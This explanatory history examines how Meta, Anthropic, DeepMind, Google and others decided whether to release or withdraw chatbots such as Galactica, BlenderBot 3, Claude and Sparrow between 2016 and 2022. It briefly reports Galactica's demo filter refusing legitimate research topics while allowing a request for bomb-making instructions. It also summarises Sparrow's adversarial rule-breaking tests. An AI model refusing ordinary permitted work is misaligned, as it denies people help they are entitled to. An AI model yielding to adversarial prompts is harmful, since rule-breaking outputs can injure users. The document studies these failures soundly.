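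The checks can't account for all of BlenderBot 3's dullness. Judges had found GPT-3 more sensible even on news questions, where BlenderBot 3 could search the web and GPT-3 could not. When crowdworkers asked BlenderBot 3 for help with various tasks, they rated only 65% of its replies as good. A less cautious version would probably have attracted more attention, but it would still have been worse at conversation than the models OpenAI was already selling.

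### What Galactica learned and how it cited

Galactica came from a small team at Meta that worked with Papers with Code, a website linking research papers to their software. The team thought scientists could not keep up with the number of publications, and wanted a model that could summarise and connect them. Their paper, *Galactica*, says they trained it on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text, 83% of it from 48 million papers. The rest included textbooks, encyclopedias, computer code, protein sequences and chemical formulas. The largest of its five versions had 120 billion parameters.

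Galactica was a base model. The team had mixed some worked questions and answers into its training text, which made it better at common tasks, but had not trained it afterwards on people's judgments of its answers. They suggested that others might do this kind of training later.

Galactica's method of citing papers helps explain the failures that followed. In the training text, the team had put special markers around the title and first author of each cited paper. Galactica therefore learned to write references the same way it wrote everything else, by predicting likely tokens. After a sentence about a type of neural network, it might correctly produce the title of the paper that introduced it, but it could also combine a plausible title with the name of someone who worked in the field.

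The Galactica team had tried identifying papers by codes instead of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations overall, but smaller models were more likely to make them up. The team chose to test how much the model could do from its parameters alone, though they expected that even larger models would eventually need to consult outside sources. Unlike BlenderBot 3, which Meta had described as a bit of research and entertainment, Galactica could not search the web.

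### What the tests had already shown

The team reported that Galactica beat larger models on many scientific tests. The table gives some of its scores.

| Task | Galactica (120 billion parameters) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a well-known equation from its name | 68.2% | GPT-3, 49.0% |
| Predicting the products of a chemical reaction | 43.1% | GPT-3, 35.1% |
| Assigning a mineral to its group | 29.4% | GPT-3, 18.3% |
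| Solving problems from MATH, a mathematics test | 20.4% | Google's PaLM, 8.8% |
| Choosing the true answer in TruthfulQA, a test covering health, law, finance and other subjects | 26% | OPT-175B, 21% |

These were good results for 2022, and they supported the team's belief that carefully chosen training text can make up for a model's smaller size. They also gave reason for caution, because Galactica got nearly a third of the equations wrong, even though the test used popular ones, and failed about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA questions.

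A model is more likely to make an error in a whole article than in a single answer, because an article contains many more factual claims. If each claim had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an article with 20 claims would have only about a 12% chance of containing no errors (0.9²⁰).

Galactica did well on the tests most relevant to the Tay affair. It produced less toxic text than the models the team compared it with, and showed fewer stereotypes on most measures. But a scientific model that avoids toxic text can still make things up. The team knew this, and wrote that a way of verifying a model's output was "critical for production applications", but left building one to future work.

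### Two days online

On 15 November 2022 the team opened a website where visitors could generate literature reviews, encyclopedia articles, lecture notes and answers to questions. The team promised "a new interface" for exploring and using human knowledge of the universe, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). LeCun tweeted that typing in some text would produce a paper with relevant references and formulas, MIT Technology Review reported.

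The site also warned that language models could hallucinate and that users should verify what they read. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* quoted the site's admission that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output". This was hard to reconcile with the site's promise, because someone who had to check every claim in a literature review would save little time by generating it.

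Users soon posted examples of Galactica's failures. Some were jokes, such as an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space and a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The model also gave 29 as the highest prime number, although there is no highest prime. When prompted about linguistic prejudice, it generated the claim that Black people had no language of their own.

Other errors were harder to spot. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and found that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." Some answers cited nonexistent papers and attributed them to real researchers, Vice reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that 85% of an article Galactica wrote about him was false. Two academics writing in The Conversation found that it used the right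 jargon from their fields but confused the details of related algorithms.

The Galactica demo's content filter refused requests about racism, AIDS, queer theory and naked mole rats, all legitimate research subjects. But it allowed a request for instructions for making a fertiliser bomb, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*.

### The dispute over the danger

Black worried less about pranks than about convincing mistakes. He predicted that Galactica's text would get into scientific submissions, where reviewers would struggle to detect it. Researchers would be cited for papers they had never written, and other authors would copy those citations into their own work. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) quoted him saying that a warning about hallucination was not enough. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to using language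 models as a source of knowledge at all. She argued that they contain information only about how words are distributed in their training text and have no access to truth.

LeCun answered that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. He compared it to a driving assistant, which helps the driver but does not replace them. He also argued that people had worried about the misuse of language models for some time and that it largely had not happened.

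The driving comparison works for an expert who uses Galactica to draft a paragraph about their own research. It works less well for a student, who may not notice a wrong date or a muddled algorithm, whereas a driver can usually see when a car is leaving its lane. LeCun's point about misuse was a fair reply to the more dramatic predictions, including Marcus's claim that Galactica could be the tipping point for a surge in misinformation. But it did not address Black's scenario, in which busy users with no malicious intent trusted what they read.

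Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, took a position between the two in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He admired the research and disliked the abuse the team received, but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, perhaps with a limited group of users. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise told The Daily Beast that Meta should have done serious user studies first. Such a trial could have been small, since Black apparently found the main problem by himself with a few questions about his own field.

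### Why the demo closed

Meta took the demo offline early on Thursday 17 November. Papers with Code thanked users for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason. LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Gizmodo reported that he also told CNET the team had been "distraught by the vitriol on Twitter".

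A year later, Pineau gave VentureBeat a different reason, saying that Meta had removed the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. She said Galactica had been a research project with a "low-key release", but people had treated it as a product for writing their papers. She also said it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training.

Her reason is sensible, but she understates what Meta claimed for Galactica at launch. People got their expectations from LeCun, who had advertised the demo as a way to generate a paper, and from the team, which had written that language models would be the next interface to scientific knowledge. The claim that Galactica hallucinated less fits its test scores, but those mostly measured short answers, and the complaints were about whole articles.

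Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, explained the release in comments that Willison (2023) reproduced. He said that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the usual number for such a model. They were overworked, he said, and "lost situational awareness" when they released "a base model without checks". The demo was meant partly to show the team what scientists would ask a language model, which would have helped with later training, but he said journalists asked it about things outside its domain. The team had assumed that people would accept the model "warts and all" because the site carried four disclaimers about hallucination.

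Taylor's account deserves some weight because he was describing his own team's work and mostly admitting error. His claim that there were no checks can't be literally true, since the team had tested the model for toxicity and truthfulness and the demo had a filter. He probably meant that nobody had checked how the demo would behave when strangers used it. He is less convincing about the journalists. The bears in space were outside Galactica's domain, but Black and the academics in The Conversation asked about their own scientific fields, as the team had hoped scientists would.

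Meta had an internal review for research. A person familiar with the process told The Philadelphia Inquirer that before publishing, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicising their work, including how people might misinterpret it. If the Galactica team went through this review, they failed to anticipate a fairly obvious misinterpretation. Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier in 2022, and an article in The Conversation suggested that team might have prevented the mistake. But the team had dealt with harms from Meta's products, and nobody has shown that it would have examined a research demo.

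### What Meta withdrew and what it left available

Meta withdrew only the website. Its notice said that the models remained available to "researchers who want to learn more about the work", which *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took to mean that people had to ask for them. Other evidence suggests that access was wider. The Conversation reported that anyone could still use the code, and LeCun later said Meta had made Galactica "available to everyone". *SciDFM* (2024) still used two of the smaller versions of Galactica for comparison with another scientific model.

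The withdrawal did little to stop deliberate fakery, because someone who wanted to mass-produce bogus papers could still run the model on their own computers, without the website's filter or warnings. Only the largest version needed a powerful server. Closing the website mainly protected casual visitors who might have believed what they read. It also protected Meta, because people could no longer take screenshots of nonsense on a page that carried its name.

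Meta closed Galactica's website but left the model's files available, which dealt only with the danger from the demo. It had done almost the opposite with BlenderBot 3, keeping the website open but requiring people to apply for access to the largest model. That arrangement makes sense if the main danger comes from what skilled people might do with a model's files.

### One company, two decisions

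| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at launch | A research chatbot that might be rude or wrong | A new interface for scientific knowledge |
| Main purpose of the demo | Collecting conversations for research | Showing what the model could do, and learning what scientists would ask |
| Where it got its facts | Its parameters and web search | Its parameters |
| Safeguards | Classifier, keyword list, prepared messages, user reports | Content filter and written warnings |
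| Audience | Adults in the United States who accepted the terms | Visitors to the website, including scientists abroad |
| Main critics | Journalists and members of the public | Scientists, many of them potential users |
| Outcome | Demo stayed open | Demo closed after about two days |

Neither the seriousness of the failures nor distrust of Meta explains why the company kept BlenderBot 3 online but withdrew Galactica. Most people would consider BlenderBot 3's antisemitic remarks worse than Galactica's invented references. Meta was also no more popular in August than in November, although Ng thought distrust of the company had made the reaction to Galactica harsher. He noted that Stability AI had faced little criticism for releasing Stable Diffusion with few safeguards.

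BlenderBot 3 and Galactica also drew some of the same criticism. In August, ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* quoted the objection that these systems "just don't understand the world that they're talking about". Bender said much the same about Galactica, so this argument cannot be why Meta changed its mind.

Meta's promises about each system probably mattered most. It had told BlenderBot 3's users to expect offensive and untrue statements, so when the chatbot made some, Pineau could point to the warning. Galactica's site had also warned users, but a reference tool that makes up references fails at its main job, while an unreliable chatbot can still be entertaining.

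Meta could also defend BlenderBot 3 by citing its flag rate of 0.11%. This flattering figure made the offensive replies look like rare exceptions, and even the later estimate of about 1% left most conversations unaffected. BlenderBot 3's safeguards helped by keeping failures rare enough to defend. The most relevant published figure for Galactica was its 26% score on TruthfulQA, which would only have helped the critics.

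Meta also had more to lose by closing the BlenderBot 3 demo than by closing Galactica's. The BlenderBot 3 experiment depended on conversations with the public, so closing the demo would have ended it after three days. The Galactica team could no longer see what scientists would ask, but it had already published its paper and released the models, and other researchers could still use both.

The identity of the critics may also have mattered. Galactica's developers built it for scientists, and scientists were publicly telling them it was dangerous, which is harder for a small, exhausted team to dismiss than a newspaper story about a rude chatbot. LeCun's remark about their distress supports this explanation, though he was annoyed with the critics and had reason to blame their tone. It is also unclear who made the decision. Ng credited the researchers with withdrawing the demo, while Pineau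 spoke of it as Meta's decision, and neither named a person or a rule. By contrast, a senior manager had publicly defended the BlenderBot 3 demo within three days.

Meta's next large language model, Llama, came out in February 2023, and researchers had to fill in a form to get it. When someone asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". But about a week after the release, someone posted a link to Llama's files on 4chan, the message board whose users had helped bring down Tay.

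## 2022: Anthropic and DeepMind keep Claude and Sparrow in the laboratory

By the time Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022, Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude and decided not to launch it. In September DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, described a chatbot called Sparrow, which it also kept in-house. DeepMind said Sparrow had too many flaws, much as Google had said of its own chatbots. Anthropic's reason was unusual because it depended on what other companies had released.

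### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic first explained the delay on 8 March 2023, in two sentences of its strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety*. The company said it had trained Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed.

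Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating the abilities of the most advanced models. Launching Claude in 2022 would have been a very public demonstration of such abilities.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put more emphasis on his fear of setting off a race, which he described to TIME in 2024 and again on the podcast WTF Is in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a launch would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once "someone else did" release a chatbot, Anthropic decided that the race had started and that it could release Claude. Amodei thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months, but he called it "very commercially expensive" and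 said it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

These accounts are compatible, since Anthropic also warned in its 2023 statement that races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. But in 2023 Anthropic said it had a better use for its model than releasing it, while by 2026 Amodei was describing the delay as a sacrifice. The 2023 statement is closer in time to the events, though Anthropic wrote it while starting to offer Claude to customers, when it had to justify the launch as well as the delay.

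Amodei's "few months" is plausible only as an upper estimate. About six months passed between the end of spring 2022 and the release of ChatGPT. Withholding Claude gained the world that much time only if Anthropic could have launched it immediately and it would have excited the public as much as ChatGPT did. Even DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had not expected ChatGPT to go viral, as he told Fulterer (2023) in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*.

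### A threshold that rivals could meet

No test of Claude alone could have met Anthropic's condition. Anthropic would still have had a reason to withhold a perfectly behaved Claude if it was far ahead of every public chatbot. A rival could have closed that gap by launching an equally capable chatbot, even one with poor safeguards, without any improvement in Claude.

A sensible argument for such a rule is that the second company to release a certain kind of chatbot adds less danger than the first, because people who want to misuse one already can and competitors already know that it is possible. Hassabis used similar reasoning about Chinchilla, DeepMind's research on training language models more efficiently. He told TIME that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether publishing the research would help less scrupulous companies. DeepMind published it, he said, partly because "we weren't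 the only people to know".

If five labs have similar chatbots and all follow Anthropic's rule, the public gets none of them. The rule's weakness is that once one lab launches, the other four are free to launch too. Hassabis later said that labs had abilities similar to ChatGPT's before OpenAI turned them into a product, according to eWeek's *Google's Hassabis*.

Anthropic also never said how it measured the gap or how small it had to be. Because it described the gap as "smaller" rather than closed, some readers in March 2023 thought Claude was still slightly ahead of anything the public could use. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had a more conventional reason for keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, which was the model's own hacking abilities.

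### The delay as a costly signal

The best-known defence of Anthropic's decision came in October 2023 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Decoding Intentions*, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner considered how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. They recommended costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender can't go back on without losing money, reputation or political support. A company that doesn't mean its claims of caution is less likely to risk those losses.

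CSET distinguished four kinds of cost. The last column applies them to Claude, and only the final entry describes something Anthropic did.

| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | What it could mean for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It suffers if it breaks a public commitment | Announcing in 2022 that Claude would stay in-house until a rival caught up |
| Sunk | It pays from the start | Building expensive test facilities before any launch |
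| Reducible | It pays at the start but can earn the money back | Making Claude easier to interpret, which might later attract customers |
| Installment | It pays in the future | Losing customers and income while rivals sell chatbots |

CSET's team called the delay an installment cost, meaning a fixed cost that the sender cannot offset over time. They argued that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released something similar, had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising its rival.

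Amodei's later remarks support the claim that Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying. But that loss is evidence of the company's sincerity only if the company expected it. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than Amodei described in 2026.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic did not say publicly at the time that it was holding back a finished chatbot, or why. Its rivals knew from its papers about an experimental assistant that it was working on chatbots, but without an announcement, the delay could not reassure OpenAI in 2022 that it had time to be careful. Anthropic explained the delay three months after ChatGPT's release, when the explanation could affect only how far people trusted Anthropic in future.

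An explanation given afterwards is also easier to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a signal partly by how hard it is to fake. A lab that had missed its deadline could have given the same explanation as Anthropic. Anthropic's papers make its explanation more believable, since one from April 2022 describes training an assistant with human feedback, but they don't show why the company didn't release Claude.

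### The allegation that OpenAI knew

In an online discussion of Anthropic's statement, one forum user alleged that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The user also guessed, with about 30% confidence, that ChatGPT owed a lot to someone who had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The allegation is unproven, and the user offered no document or named witness.

Another participant replied that OpenAI might have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic was showing restraint. Building a model in secret speeds up a race less than building one that competitors hear about, and launching it speeds up the race most. On this view, a leak would have reduced the benefit of the delay but not eliminated it, and OpenAI was still responsible for its own launch. But a leak would be a problem for CSET's argument, because the one rival that learned of Claude in time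 would have treated it as a reason to hurry.

### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Some people believed that Anthropic had promised never to be first. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, thought it had committed to not advancing the frontier, according to forum posts that cite a comment of his that later disappeared. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled that a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 left him thinking Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only "second-best models" and wait for someone else to move first.

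The dispute became serious in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, or at least of changing its policy without saying so. One argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious when a company is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. That critic paraphrased some Anthropic employees as saying that the company had never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, and that doing so had only been its rough strategy at the time.

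Anthropic's published statements support the employees. In March 2023 the company described what it "generally" did and what it aimed to do, and said it planned to make public commitments about safety standards in the near future. It did not promise to stay behind its competitors. The critics rely on later accounts of private conversations, and nobody has produced a written promise.

Still, Moskovitz and Gwern described much the same policy, and the timing of Claude's release fits it. Amodei most likely told people that Anthropic would let others go first, but did not make clear how long that would last. A public promise would have tied Anthropic's hands, in CSET's terms, because everyone could have seen Anthropic break it. If Gwern remembers the date correctly, the policy was a month older than ChatGPT, so Anthropic did not invent it afterwards to make a late launch look principled.

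### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind was much more open about Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) explained how the lab turned a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla into a chatbot that answered factual questions and looked things up on Google.

DeepMind wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening", and others banned stereotypes, financial advice and claims to have feelings. DeepMind kept its raters' verdicts on each rule separate, whereas Google had combined its raters' verdicts on LaMDA into a single safety score.

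An experiment with 1,078 conversations supported this choice. About half the participants tried to make an early version of the chatbot break one particular rule, and the rest tried to make it say anything harmful. Other people then judged the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule, but only 0.37 on whether it had said something harmful in general. Participants also rarely asked for financial advice unless they were assigned the rule about it. But at least 19 of the general conversations included harms that no specific rule covered, so a list of rules can't replace open-ended testing.

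DeepMind trained Sparrow with RLHF, using two kinds of human judgment. In one task, people picked the best of several possible replies. In the other, they tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a given rule and then reported whether it had. DeepMind trained one reward model on each kind of judgment, then trained Sparrow to score well on both.

Sparrow also compared several replies before answering. It wrote four without searching and four using search results, and showed the user the one with the highest score:

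score = P × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much people would like the reply, with 0.5 for an average one. Each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Suppose all 23 rules count. A reply with a P of 0.5 that is certain to follow them all scores 0.50. Another has a P of 0.6 and is certain to follow 22 rules, but has only a 10% chance of following the last. It scores 0.6 × 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.54, so the user sees the second reply despite its estimated 90% chance of breaking a rule. Sparrow's training made bad replies rarer, but its final choice still let a reply's appeal make up for a likely broken rule, whereas LaMDA's safety cut-off did not let appeal make up for a low safety score.

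### How well Sparrow did

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reported that people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original chatbot, which had only written examples of good behaviour to imitate, broke rules about three times as often.

Despite the average improvement, Glaese and colleagues found no improvement on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions (small slights against a group), medical advice and legal advice. They suspected that Sparrow was finding convincing web pages to support bad answers. They had also collected less training data on these rules, to protect the people who would have had to provoke and read the replies. These failures were important because insults had contributed to Tay's withdrawal and bad medical advice could injure someone.

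The training also made some biases worse. On a test with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means the chatbot always follows them. The score apparently rose because the trained chatbot was less willing to say that it didn't know. Rules about single replies can't easily prevent this kind of bias. For example, a chatbot could follow a rule against saying that women make bad scientists and still rarely mention women scientists.

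When Sparrow used a search result, it showed the user the passage beside its answer. Raters judged 78% of these answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by the passage. DeepMind overstated this result by announcing it as the rate for all factual questions. When raters thought an answer needed evidence, Sparrow gave it only 84% of the time, so the combined rate was about 66%, although Sparrow was right to decline to answer in some of the remaining cases.

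A supported answer can also be false if the web page behind it is wrong. In a check of 100 conversations, the researchers themselves rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The people asking the questions had not been trying to make Sparrow fail, and the researchers admitted that anyone who did try would find errors easily.

### DeepMind's plans for a release

DeepMind called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's leaders, told VentureBeat (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*) that the company had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked whether Sparrow might end up in a general assistant or in more specialised products, he said, "We're not close to there." The published results support his assessment, and Glaese and colleagues had also written that the rules needed substantial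 expansion before real-world use. Neither they nor Irving said how rarely Sparrow would have to break its rules to be ready for release.

In January 2023, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for invited users, some time that year. The magazine said DeepMind was taking its time so it could work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. This is puzzling because Sparrow had been citing sources since September, though DeepMind may have wanted to improve the feature. The concern was now about beating a competitor's product, whereas Irving had talked about bias.

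It is unclear whether ChatGPT changed Hassabis's mind, because the dates are uncertain. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, wrote that he had interviewed Hassabis for the earlier article in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis's warning against "moving fast and breaking things" dates from then. The comparison with ChatGPT must have come later, and the plan for a beta could be from before or after the release.

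DeepMind had an internal committee that reviewed ethical questions, and the company's executives settled any disagreements. No account records whether the committee ruled on Sparrow. In an interview published in February 2023, Hassabis told Fulterer that DeepMind was still working out what its planned answer to ChatGPT had to be able to do before the public could use it. He asked how many mistakes people should tolerate in medical advice.

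In early March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that a wider release of Sparrow was still expected that year. On 20 April, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind had merged with Brain, Google's other main AI research team. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Sparrow never came out under its own name. Google had opened Bard to the public in March and probably saw little point in launching a competing chatbot.

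## 2018 to 2022: the written standards for release and the decisions made under them

DeepMind published no release threshold for Sparrow, and no one else had one it could adopt. By late 2022 Google had AI principles and a process for reviewing products against them, and researchers, a non-profit and a group of three AI companies had published advice on releasing models. All of these listed things a lab should consider, but none set a score that a chatbot had to reach.

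### Google's principles and reviews

Google announced its AI Principles in 2018, the year its staff protested against its work on a US military drone project. It set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and building and testing for safety, and ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons. It promised to go ahead only where it believed the likely benefits would "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. Google called the principles "concrete standards", but six months later described them as "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility".

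The principles included no penalty for breaking them. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how the company would be accountable for following them.

Google set up reviews to apply the principles. A team could request one before launching a product, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Reviewers considered how serious a harm would be and how often it was likely to happen. They also looked at earlier decisions, a method that Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law. They could approve the product, approve it with conditions or reject it. A council of senior executives made decisions that might affect several products.

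In 2021 that council considered large language models. It allowed research to continue "cautiously" but decided that no such model should launch without a full review, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). LaMDA therefore had to be reviewed before any launch, but the outcome depended on the reviewers' judgement. It had been through eleven reviews by the time of Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). In that report, four years after announcing the principles, Google wrote that it had adopted a new risk framework partly to develop "clearer standards of acceptable risk".

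Google's reviews stopped some products. In 2019 a committee in its cloud business decided against a tool for judging people's creditworthiness because it might discriminate by gender or race. In 2022 Google withheld Imagen, an image generator, after small internal tests suggested that it favoured lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes. But its AI principles set no penalty for executives who approved a product that fell short of them, and the council with the final say consisted entirely of Google executives.

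### Advice for other developers

Dinan and colleagues wrote their 2021 framework to help researchers decide whether to release a conversational model. They named three kinds of failure: making offensive remarks (the Instigator or Tay effect), agreeing with hateful remarks (the Yea-Sayer or Eliza effect) and giving dangerous advice (the Impostor effect). Eliza was an early chatbot that mostly repeated users' own words back to them.

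The framework has eight steps. Researchers should define what the model is for, work out who will use it, anticipate its effects, test for them and consult people outside the team. They should also set policies on its use, tell users about its limits and give them a way to report problems. For a public demo, the suggested policies included a minimum age, a cap on the number of users and the option of cutting off access if a new danger appeared. Meta's BlenderBot 3 demo followed much of this advice.

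Dinan and colleagues did not intend the framework to be prescriptive or to block useful research except in extreme circumstances. A lab could complete all eight steps, find serious faults and still launch.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) covers AI research in general. The Partnership, a non-profit of companies, academics and campaigners, asked researchers to discuss the likely consequences of their work and report how much computing power they used. It asked research leaders to review risks early and praise staff who pointed them out. It also asked conferences and journals to judge how seriously authors had considered the consequences, and to send risky papers to a separate panel.

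Conferences and journals could enforce this advice by rejecting papers, but a company could put a chatbot online without submitting a paper. The Partnership acknowledged that it had concentrated on publication, and noted that industries such as aviation had clear safety standards for their products while the AI industry had nothing similar.

In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published the advice that applied most directly to running a chatbot. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) calls the recommendations "preliminary" and applicable to any organisation that develops or deploys such models. The companies asked providers to prohibit harmful uses, enforce the prohibition, evaluate their models thoroughly and document known weaknesses. They also asked for decent working conditions for the people who review models'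 output.

Providers could cut off customers who broke their rules, but faced no penalty themselves for ignoring the recommendations. The wording also gave the three companies wide discretion. It said only that enforcement "may include" approving customers' applications before launch, so OpenAI did not breach the recommendations when it stopped requiring that approval less than five months later.

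### What each lab measured before it decided

None of the labs in this table published a numerical release threshold before making its decision.

| Lab and decision | Stated ground | Measurement available | Who decided | Pass mark published in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft withdraws Tay, 2016 | Offensive tweets after a coordinated attack | User studies, results unpublished | Microsoft, nobody named | No |
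| Amazon suspends Alexa Prize bots, 2017 | Profane or offensive replies | Automatic monitoring | Amazon, sometimes reportedly Jeff Bezos | No, but detecting an offensive reply led to suspension |
| OpenAI stages GPT-2, 2019 | Malicious use | Readers' ratings, detector accuracy, forum monitoring | OpenAI, nobody named | No |
| Microsoft withholds DialoGPT's decoder, 2019 | Occasional toxic output | Ratings of how human the replies seemed | Microsoft, nobody named | No |
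| Google withholds Meena, 2020 | Safety and bias | Sensibleness and specificity, not safety | Google's leadership | No |
| OpenAI gates GPT-3, 2020 | Safety, income and the model's size | Review of each application | OpenAI, nobody named | No |
| Scatter Lab suspends Lee Luda, 2021 | Hateful replies and leaked personal data | Six months of trials, results unpublished | Scatter Lab, nobody named | No |
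| Google withholds LaMDA, 2021 to 2022 | Safety, fairness and product quality | 95.2% of replies safe, 73.2% of factual replies supported | Google executives | No |
| Anthropic withholds Claude, 2022 | Safety research, and Claude's lead over public chatbots | None published for the size of the lead | Anthropic, nobody named | No |
| Meta keeps BlenderBot 3 online, 2022 | Research needs conversations with the public | Users flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate | Meta, defended by Joelle Pineau | No |
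| DeepMind withholds Sparrow, 2022 | Biases and other flaws | Testers made it break a rule in 8% of attempts | DeepMind, nobody named | No |
| Meta withdraws Galactica's demo, 2022 | None at first; later, to avoid misleading people | 26% on a test of truthfulness | Unclear whether the team or its managers | No |

A few published standards resemble thresholds for releasing or withdrawing a model. OpenAI had estimated how accurate a detector of GPT-2's text would need to be, but released the full model without a detector that accurate. LaMDA's safety cut-off applied to individual replies, not to the decision to launch. Amazon's suspension rule was the clearest, but Amazon did not say how often a bot could offend people before being permanently removed.

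Labs may also have had private thresholds. Google probably had no company-wide threshold, since its work on acceptable risk was unfinished, but the other labs published too little about their internal decisions for outsiders to know whether they had any.

Companies could be precise when the authorities were involved. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that in January 2021, while two Korean agencies were investigating, Scatter Lab said it would destroy Lee Luda's database and conversation model as soon as the investigations ended. An investigator could check whether the company had done so, unlike Microsoft's condition for bringing back Tay, which was that the company be confident enough.

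### What a pass mark would have changed for LaMDA

One of Google's principles was that AI should "be built and tested for safety". This is general enough that two sensible executives could look at LaMDA's results and disagree about whether the chatbot met it. One might point to how much the extra training had improved its safety, and the other to the millions of people who would use it.

If Google had instead required raters to judge at least 98% of LaMDA's replies to the 1,458 test messages as safe, LaMDA would have failed with its score of 95.2%, whatever the executives thought of its prospects. De Freitas and Shazeer would have known how far it had to improve. To launch it later at 95%, Google would have had to change the rule.

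The lab still has to decide how many unsafe replies are acceptable. But it decides before it knows the result, when it is harder to adjust the standard to fit a decision it already prefers.

A pass mark also has to allow for chance. If the replies are independent, the margin of error on LaMDA's score is

1.96 × √(0.952 × 0.048 / 1,458) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points either way. A pass mark of 95% would therefore have been too close to call, because LaMDA might have failed with a different set of similar messages.

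Microsoft moved some way towards this approach in June 2022, when its Responsible AI Standard required teams to define "Responsible Release Criteria", including performance metrics, for at least one of the standard's goals. Microsoft presented this as more practical than the high-level principles that had dominated the field. Because teams set their own criteria, they could still choose easy targets, but they had to write them down.

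### Most decisions were about how much access to give

A single pass mark suits a yes-or-no decision, but labs often had several options. Solaiman arranged these in order of openness in 2023:

- fully closed, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher
- staged release, such as GPT-2
- hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, such as ChatGPT
- access through an API, such as GPT-3
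- downloadable
- fully open, with the training data and other components also available

Greater openness makes a model easier for outsiders to study but harder for the developer to control.

Many of the decisions in the table moved a model along this scale but not to either end. Google moved LaMDA from closed to tightly limited hosted access, Microsoft made DialoGPT downloadable without its decoder, and Meta ended hosted access to Galactica but left its files available. Meta treated the smaller and largest versions of BlenderBot 3 differently, so that model has two positions on the scale.

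A lab would therefore need a different safety standard for each kind of access. A chatbot that replies unsafely to 5% of hostile messages may be acceptable for 50 researchers who know its faults, but not for a website open to children. The standard should be stricter still for a model that people can download, because the lab can't take the files back.

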